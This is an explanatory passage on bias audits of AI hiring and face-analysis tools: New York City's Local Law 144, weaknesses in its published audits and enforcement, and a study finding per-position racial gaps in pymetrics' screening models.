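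These results suggest that public naming works, but they don't prove it. The first round did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The sample was only five companies, and the auditors did not choose at random which ones to name. The named companies may have been preparing updates anyway, at a time when face analysis was improving quickly. They could also have tuned their programs to do well on a test they now knew about.

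*Saving Face* (2020) makes this last explanation less likely, because it used a different set of photographs, of celebrities, called CelebSET. By then Amazon had also been through a public audit and released an update. In gender classification, Amazon's gap between the best and worst subgroups was 0.50 percentage points, and Microsoft's was 0.25. Clarifai had a gap of 19.10 points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

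The same paper found that Amazon and Microsoft had smaller gaps in gender classification, the task auditors had publicly tested, than in the other tasks. Audits may therefore lead companies to fix only what the auditors measured. A narrow audit can also miss a more basic problem, since the paper argues that classifying people by gender can be harmful even when the answer is correct.

Gender Shades had advantages that an audit of hiring software usually lacks. The auditors could submit photographs without the companies' help, compare the software's output with a gender label they already had for each photograph, and repeat the test on the same photographs. An outsider who wants to know how a hiring tool treats real applicants needs the employer's records, and even the employer seldom knows which rejected applicants could have done the job.

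### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to solve the problem of access by requiring employers to commission the audits. The city enacted it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

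The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion in the city. Remote jobs count if they report mainly to a New York office. The tool must rely on machine learning, statistics or similar methods, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool does so only if the employer

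- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for an employer with such a tool. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

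For tools that accept or reject people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor computes a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then uses either rate to calculate impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability.

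Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an audit's results. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with the law by publishing that figure and sending the notices, and may keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a separate agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination laws. The drafters expected change to come mostly from publicity. Applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers and vendors a reason to offer fairer ones.

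### Employers decide whether they are covered

Publicity can work only if applicants can find the audits. Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for them as if they were applying for jobs. Of the 391 employers the students checked, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice about the tool.

The evidence does not show that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, or because it has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have posted the report somewhere the students did not look, or may have sent the notice by email, which the law allows. Less innocent reasons are also possible, such as not knowing about the law or keeping an unfavourable audit secret.

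Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether there should have been one. The term does not imply that the employer did anything wrong.

The definition of a covered tool causes much of the trouble. Suppose two employers rent the same model. The first weights the score at 50%, the interview at 30% and experience at 20%. The second weights the score at 40% and the interview at 60%. Only the first employer is covered, although the same biased score could keep an applicant from getting the job at either. Applicants cannot see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's reading of the definition.

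An audit law therefore needs a scope that an outsider can check. It could cover every tool that scores, ranks or rejects applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the tool. This would bring in many low-risk tools and raise employers' costs. But Wright and colleagues conclude that, under the present definition, researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it, or made it harder to monitor.

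### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. These included about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software often includes automated screening, but not all of it would fall under the law.

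Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. The smaller sample had 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of them are below 0.8, the average report contains about one low ratio, so many reports can contain at least one.

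An audit with 30 ratios can easily contain a low one by chance, so the 53% also doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. All of the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, where the groups are smaller, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of the White group's, and in the rest there was no clear pattern.

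A more serious problem is that some audits used data that contained no evidence about the tool. The law allows an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. Some of these audits used scores from a random number generator, which give every group the same expected rate whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

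Audits that use real records can also mislead, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 50 of each, and the tenth selects 50 men and 20 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.94. All ten can publish that figure, including the one whose own ratio is 0.4. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Four large companies, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seemed to share results from the same analyses.

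The use of the median as a cut-off is another weak point. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women receive scores, and the men's scores are more spread out. If 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. An employer that interviews only the top tenth might see 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33. The audit would report the first ratio, although the second describes who gets an interview. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, with attention to the cut-offs employers use.

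To do that, the auditor needs the employer's records and cut-offs, but Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor must have. In interviews cited by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed. The published reports seldom state what the auditor could see.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor then leaves them out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those counted.

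Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose an audit knows of a_app applicants from group a, of whom the tool selected a_sel, and there are x further applicants whose group nobody knows. If all x belonged to group a, the group's true selection rate SR would lie between these limits:

a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x).

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unclassified people, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

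For example, an audit leaves out 100 people of unknown sex. It counts 1,000 men, of whom the tool selected 550 (55%), and 400 women, of whom it selected 200 (50%). Without the 100 people, the women's impact ratio is a comfortable 0.91.

| Assumption about the 100 people | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 200/400 = 50% | 0.91 |
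| All women, all rejected | 200/500 = 40% | 0.73 |
| All women, all selected | 300/500 = 60% | 1.09 |

The published audit therefore cannot show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. In the audits that reported how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the least favourable assumption about those people.

That assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. The unclassified people are unlikely to all belong to one group, and even less likely to have all had the same result. When they assumed instead that unclassified people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. The true figure depends on who declines to answer, and people who fear discrimination may be more likely to decline.

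Auditors can narrow the range without asking anyone for more information, because the employer knows whom it selected. If the tool selected 50 of the 100 unclassified people, the worst case is that the 50 rejected people are women and the 50 selected people are men. The selection rates are then 200/450 for women and 600/1,050 for men, a ratio of 0.78, which is still just below the threshold. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish both these uncertainty limits and the results for people whose group is unknown.

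### No standard and no duty to respond

Auditors used different rules for deciding which groups could serve as the comparison when they calculated the impact ratio. As a result, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which would be impossible if every rate were divided by the highest.

They also had no common rule for judging a tool from its figures. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when group membership was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which impact ratios cannot establish.

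A stated standard would make such claims easier to check. But a law that required every ratio to reach 0.8 would punish employers for chance results in small groups, and might push them into corrections that federal law forbids. A more sensible law would require an investigation when a gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The employer would then have to publish its explanation or its fix, and test the tool again. Gerchick and colleagues propose, more modestly, that every report should state who reviewed the results and how the organisation decides what to change.

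Testing again is useful only if the two results are comparable. Gerchick and colleagues found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and most gave no version number or other sign of whether the tool had changed. If a ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had repaired the model or the auditor had picked different records. Raji and Buolamwini could report progress because they used the same photographs and groups both times.

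The city keeps no central collection of audit reports, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier result. One report disappeared before the team had saved it properly, so they had to drop it from their study. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and to keep earlier audits available. Job seekers could then look up an employer in one place, and inspectors could see which employers' annual audits were overdue.

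### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 prohibits auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

This arrangement lets employers choose the most favourable result. Suppose there are four defensible ways of selecting the data, and each has an independent 40% chance of giving an impact ratio above 0.8. An employer that tries all four and publishes the best result has an 87% chance of a passing figure. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues they worried that the law's vagueness could help bad actors pick favourable results.

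There is little direct evidence that paying the auditor changed the findings. More than half of the audits reported a low ratio, so auditors were not hiding every unfavourable number. Independence also does not make up for poor data, because even an honest auditor who receives only pooled records will miss what one employer does. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing or accrediting auditors and paying rewards for finding bias, as software companies do for security flaws.

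### Why an employer might prefer not to know

Employers can reasonably complain that the law puts those who obey it at a disadvantage. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, while one that never commissions an audit creates no such record. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered companies a "safe harbour" from liability for what they disclose under a local law.

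The penalties do little to offset this risk. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the maximum, its expected cost is about $5,500. An audit would require paying the auditor, spending staff time assembling the data, and risking a discrimination case that could cost far more than the fine. The law is also unclear about whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so nobody can calculate the real maximum.

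Lawyers' advice reflects these incentives. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. Such a review is better than none and may well lead an employer to repair a bad tool, but applicants and regulators may never learn the results.

A safe harbour would encourage disclosure, but it would be unfair to applicants if it protected an employer that published a large gap and then did nothing. A narrower version could protect only employers that investigate and fix what they find within a fixed time. Connecticut's law, which starts in October 2027, is milder. It doesn't require bias audits but lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

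### Responsibility along a chain of vendors

Local Law 144 binds employers and employment agencies but not the vendors of their tools, so the company that must audit a tool often cannot fix the problems an audit reveals. Wright and colleagues explain that New York City can regulate employers in its territory but not software developers based elsewhere. The employer and its auditor usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how its model works.

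The vendor can fairly reply that customers use its scores differently. A model's scores may pass an audit at the median, but one customer may then set a very high cut-off, while another uses the scores only to arrange interviews. A recruiter may also ignore the ranking altogether. If the final selection rates are unequal, the cause may be the model, the cut-off or the recruiter, and an audit that pools all the customers cannot separate these causes. The Barcelona employment agency had the same difficulty, although it cooperated fully with its auditor.

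Contracts can help close this gap. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to make vendors promise transparency, support for audits and notice when the tool changes. A large employer can insist on these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. A law could instead give each company a duty that matches what it controls. The vendor would test the model and supply the data, and the employer would test the results at its own cut-off. Someone would still have to check the whole process, because a model and a cut-off that each look acceptable can together produce a large gap between groups.

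### Two complaints in two years

Until 2026, the city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about automated hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to 311, the city's general hotline, 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A more basic reason is that rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone whether it needed an audit.

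The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has fully investigated. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. The difference between 1 and 17 is hard to explain unless the department's checks were superficial. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such cases or asked the city's technology office to help decide whether a company had broken the law.

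A few months earlier, Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She described an "education-first approach" and said there had been few complaints. The lack of money was a real handicap. But given what happened to the test calls, the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers complied.

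In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. The department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, closer checks of audits and more help from the technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found.

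The refusals matter more than most of the promises, because a better hotline helps only people who already suspect a violation, and the law's design keeps most applicants from suspecting one. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power and rarely uses it.

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. In an April speech, *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that more disclosure can correct large imbalances of power. He called for clear standards, public accountability and "vigorous enforcement". His examples were minimum pay for delivery workers and predictable shifts, where a company either meets the rule or breaks it. Local Law 144 is almost the opposite,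 since it requires disclosure but sets no standard for the result.

His department's early settlements also concerned pay and scheduling. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* reports $5 million from three delivery companies and more than $1.8 million for fast-food and retail workers. On hiring tools, little had changed yet. In August, Cunningham and Witt wrote that compliance could tighten quickly if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

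The New York City Council has taken up the subject again. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office for AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. It would make complaints easier to file, but the department would still need to look for employers nobody complains about. The department declined to create a process for finding them before Levine took over, and he can reverse that decision.

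## What happened when one hiring vendor used both constraints and an audit?

Pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, limited the gap between groups in each model before releasing it. It also paid outside researchers to inspect its code, and they confirmed that the safeguards worked as the company described. But when it later gave another team the records of four million real applications, that team found large racial gaps at particular jobs.

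### From games to a hiring model

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games. One of them involves popping balloons and measures willingness to take risks, while others aim to measure traits such as trust, planning and processing speed. Software turns the way each person plays into features, and pymetrics builds a separate model for each client:

1. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role play the games. These people, whom the employer has identified as good performers, are the positive examples.
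2. A sample of earlier players from the company's database provides the negative examples.
3. A program searches for a combination of features that separates the two sets of people well and keeps the gaps between demographic groups small.
4. A data scientist tests the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group.
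5. Pymetrics releases the model only if the lowest impact ratio is at least 0.8. If no model passes, its staff go back to the employer and reconsider which employees should be the examples.

The model never receives race or gender as an input. The vendor enforces the fairness limit through its choice of features and a final test, whereas the reductions method penalizes the gap. The model also learns which applicants resemble the employer's current staff, which is not quite the same as learning which applicants could do the job.

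### What the auditors checked

Researchers from Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, explains that pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in full, before the researchers delivered their findings. They did not tell the company which tests they planned, and they could publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

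The auditors saw the source code, internal documents and the working files for seven models that pymetrics had built for clients. The company picked five at random from recent projects and included a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data, so the auditors worked mostly on that model.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for five racial and ethnic groups and two genders |
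| Does training use race or gender? | No, and it uses no obvious proxies such as postcodes |
| Can a client get a biased model through the test by supplying manipulated employee data? | Every attempt failed |
| Could staff release a model without testing it? | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist reviews each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the method of filling in missing game results distort the test? | Some groups had more missing results, but this had no substantial effect on the impact ratios |

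Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender. They did not study whether the games predict job performance, and their conclusions did not cover models customised for particular clients. They also left out the company's yearly tests of released models on real applicants.

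That last exclusion matters because Wilson and colleagues could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job, and they warned that a mismatch could make the fairness test wrong. They considered the yearly tests a reasonable safeguard but had not checked them. In their summary, they nevertheless wrote that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", which an employer could easily take as a statement about its own applicants.

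### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines what the released models did. The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each application, a model either recommended the applicant or did not. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as rejection because positions received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all.

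When the researchers pooled all the positions, every group passed the four-fifths rule, as it had in an earlier analysis by the company's staff. They then separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. A position counted as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
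|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction for multiple tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions, after correction | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

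The correction is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true rates were equal. With m tests, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × k/m, and the procedure accepts every result up to the last one that meets its limit. With 800 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.005 for the 80th. The procedure is meant to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the accepted results, on average.

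Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions. There were nearly as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants, so chance should have produced about as many false alarms for both groups, but only 6 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants.

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have succeeded. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants.

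Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but that figure is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%.

The combinations of race and gender that the auditors had left out show a similar pattern. Positions with adverse impact against Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, and positions with adverse impact against Black men received 35% of Black men's. These shares are higher than the share for Black applicants as a whole, partly because each group is compared with the highest rate among a larger number of groups.

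### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each job attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,100 (55%) | 1,100 (55%) | 1.00 |

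Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, but the pooled figures show perfect equality. A Black applicant rejected for the finance job gains nothing when selection for the warehouse job favors other Black applicants.

Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, used a similar example in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A* and said it was roughly the pattern they had found. The published figures point more towards dilution than cancellation, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. A 29-point gap that affects about a quarter of a group's applications averages only 7 or 8 points across all of them. With a White rate of 58.3%, a 7- or 8-point gap still gives a ratio of about 0.87. A vendor can therefore pass a pooled test without favouring Black applicants in any position, as long as most of its positions have small gaps.

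Smaller pools also hid adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped the positions by broad occupation, only Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one in six of the positions tested had adverse impact against them.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the per-position test is correct because adverse impact is assessed job by job under US guidelines. Pymetrics' own testing procedure, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, also called for calculating impact ratios separately for each combination of position and location. But the company's published analysis reported aggregate results, and New York City's guidance for Local Law 144 appears to let vendors pool their data in the same way.

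### Why models that passed still produced gaps

The most plausible explanation is the mismatch the auditors had warned about. The bias group consisted of people who had applied for many kinds of jobs and had chosen to state their race. A model that passed on this group could still fail on applicants for a particular job, as in the earlier example of a hiring model used in two cities.

Real applicants may have differed from earlier players. Pymetrics usually set its cut-off at the 50th percentile of scores, yet it recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. If the percentiles came from earlier players, the new applicants scored higher than those players. This does not show that the difference varied by race, which would create a gap between racial groups.

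Sampling error in the bias group is a much weaker explanation. A bias group of 10,000 has about 2,000 people from each of five racial groups, so chance would shift the measured gap between two of them by only about 3 points either way. A shift that small could move a model from just above the limit to just below it, but could not produce a 29-point gap.

Bana offered two other guesses. One is that the way people play is a proxy for race. Attitudes to risk, for example, may differ for someone living in poverty. The other is that the employees used as positive examples were not diverse. Either could make a model favour one group, but neither alone explains why the gap did not appear in the bias group. Customised models are another possible explanation, because clients could ask for changes to the fairness test.

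Bommasani and colleagues tested none of these explanations. Bana told Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." Her co-author Dan Jurafsky also said the cause was unknown, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). To test the mismatch, researchers would need each model's results on its own bias group to compare with its results on the people who applied.

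The study also has no unconstrained models for comparison. The gaps might have been larger or more common if pymetrics had not limited them before release. The results don't show that the auditors made a mistake, because the auditors tested the procedure for releasing models, not the outcomes for applicants.

### The same person, rejected everywhere

Using one vendor for many employers also creates the risk that a person applies to several positions and the models recommend them for none. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. It happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of the 522 people who applied to ten.

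Chance alone would produce far fewer such cases. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If that rate applied to every position and all the decisions were independent, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected every time, and about 0.02% of people with ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on the actual rejection rate for each position, and found that the observed share of people rejected every time was significantly higher for every number of applications.

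One cause is that Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice. Few people did this. More often, the models were different but gave similar weight to the same stored results.

Some of the excess may have nothing to do with the shared vendor, because independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. The comparison therefore cannot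 show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

A simulation gives better evidence about what applicants can do. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for everything by the vendor's own measure. The researchers then limited each person to models they might realistically have encountered, meaning those that had screened some of the same applicants as the models the person actually faced. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

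An audit of one employer cannot detect this problem. Suppose four employers each reject 40% of applicants in every group. If they decide independently, about 26 of every 1,000 people who apply to all four will be rejected everywhere. If they use the same model and the same stored results, 400 will. In both cases, each employer's records show a 40% rejection rate for every group. To see the difference, an auditor needs records that track each person across employers, which a shared vendor is likely to have but a single employer is not.

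### Missing answers and the vendor's silence

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their count of affected people and positions too low, partly because positions with few answers dropped out of the analysis. The missing data could also distort the measured gaps in either direction if people who withheld their race had different results from those who stated it.

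The data shows which applicants the models recommended, but not whom the employers interviewed or hired. It also does not show whether rejected applicants could have done the work, so the gaps do not prove that the models were unlawful or that a fairer model would have predicted equally well. To gather some of this missing evidence, Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants past the screen and see how they fare. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule is only a point of comparison.

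The findings concern one vendor's games and may not apply to software that reads résumés. They are also limited evidence about the product today, because the records end in December 2022. Harver, a hiring-software company, announced in August 2022 that it had bought pymetrics (Harver, 2022). *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver did not respond to a request for comment. Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* reports that its journalists could not reach pymetrics before publication.

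Pymetrics had given the researchers unusual freedom. Their agreement let the company read the paper 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but it could not block the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.
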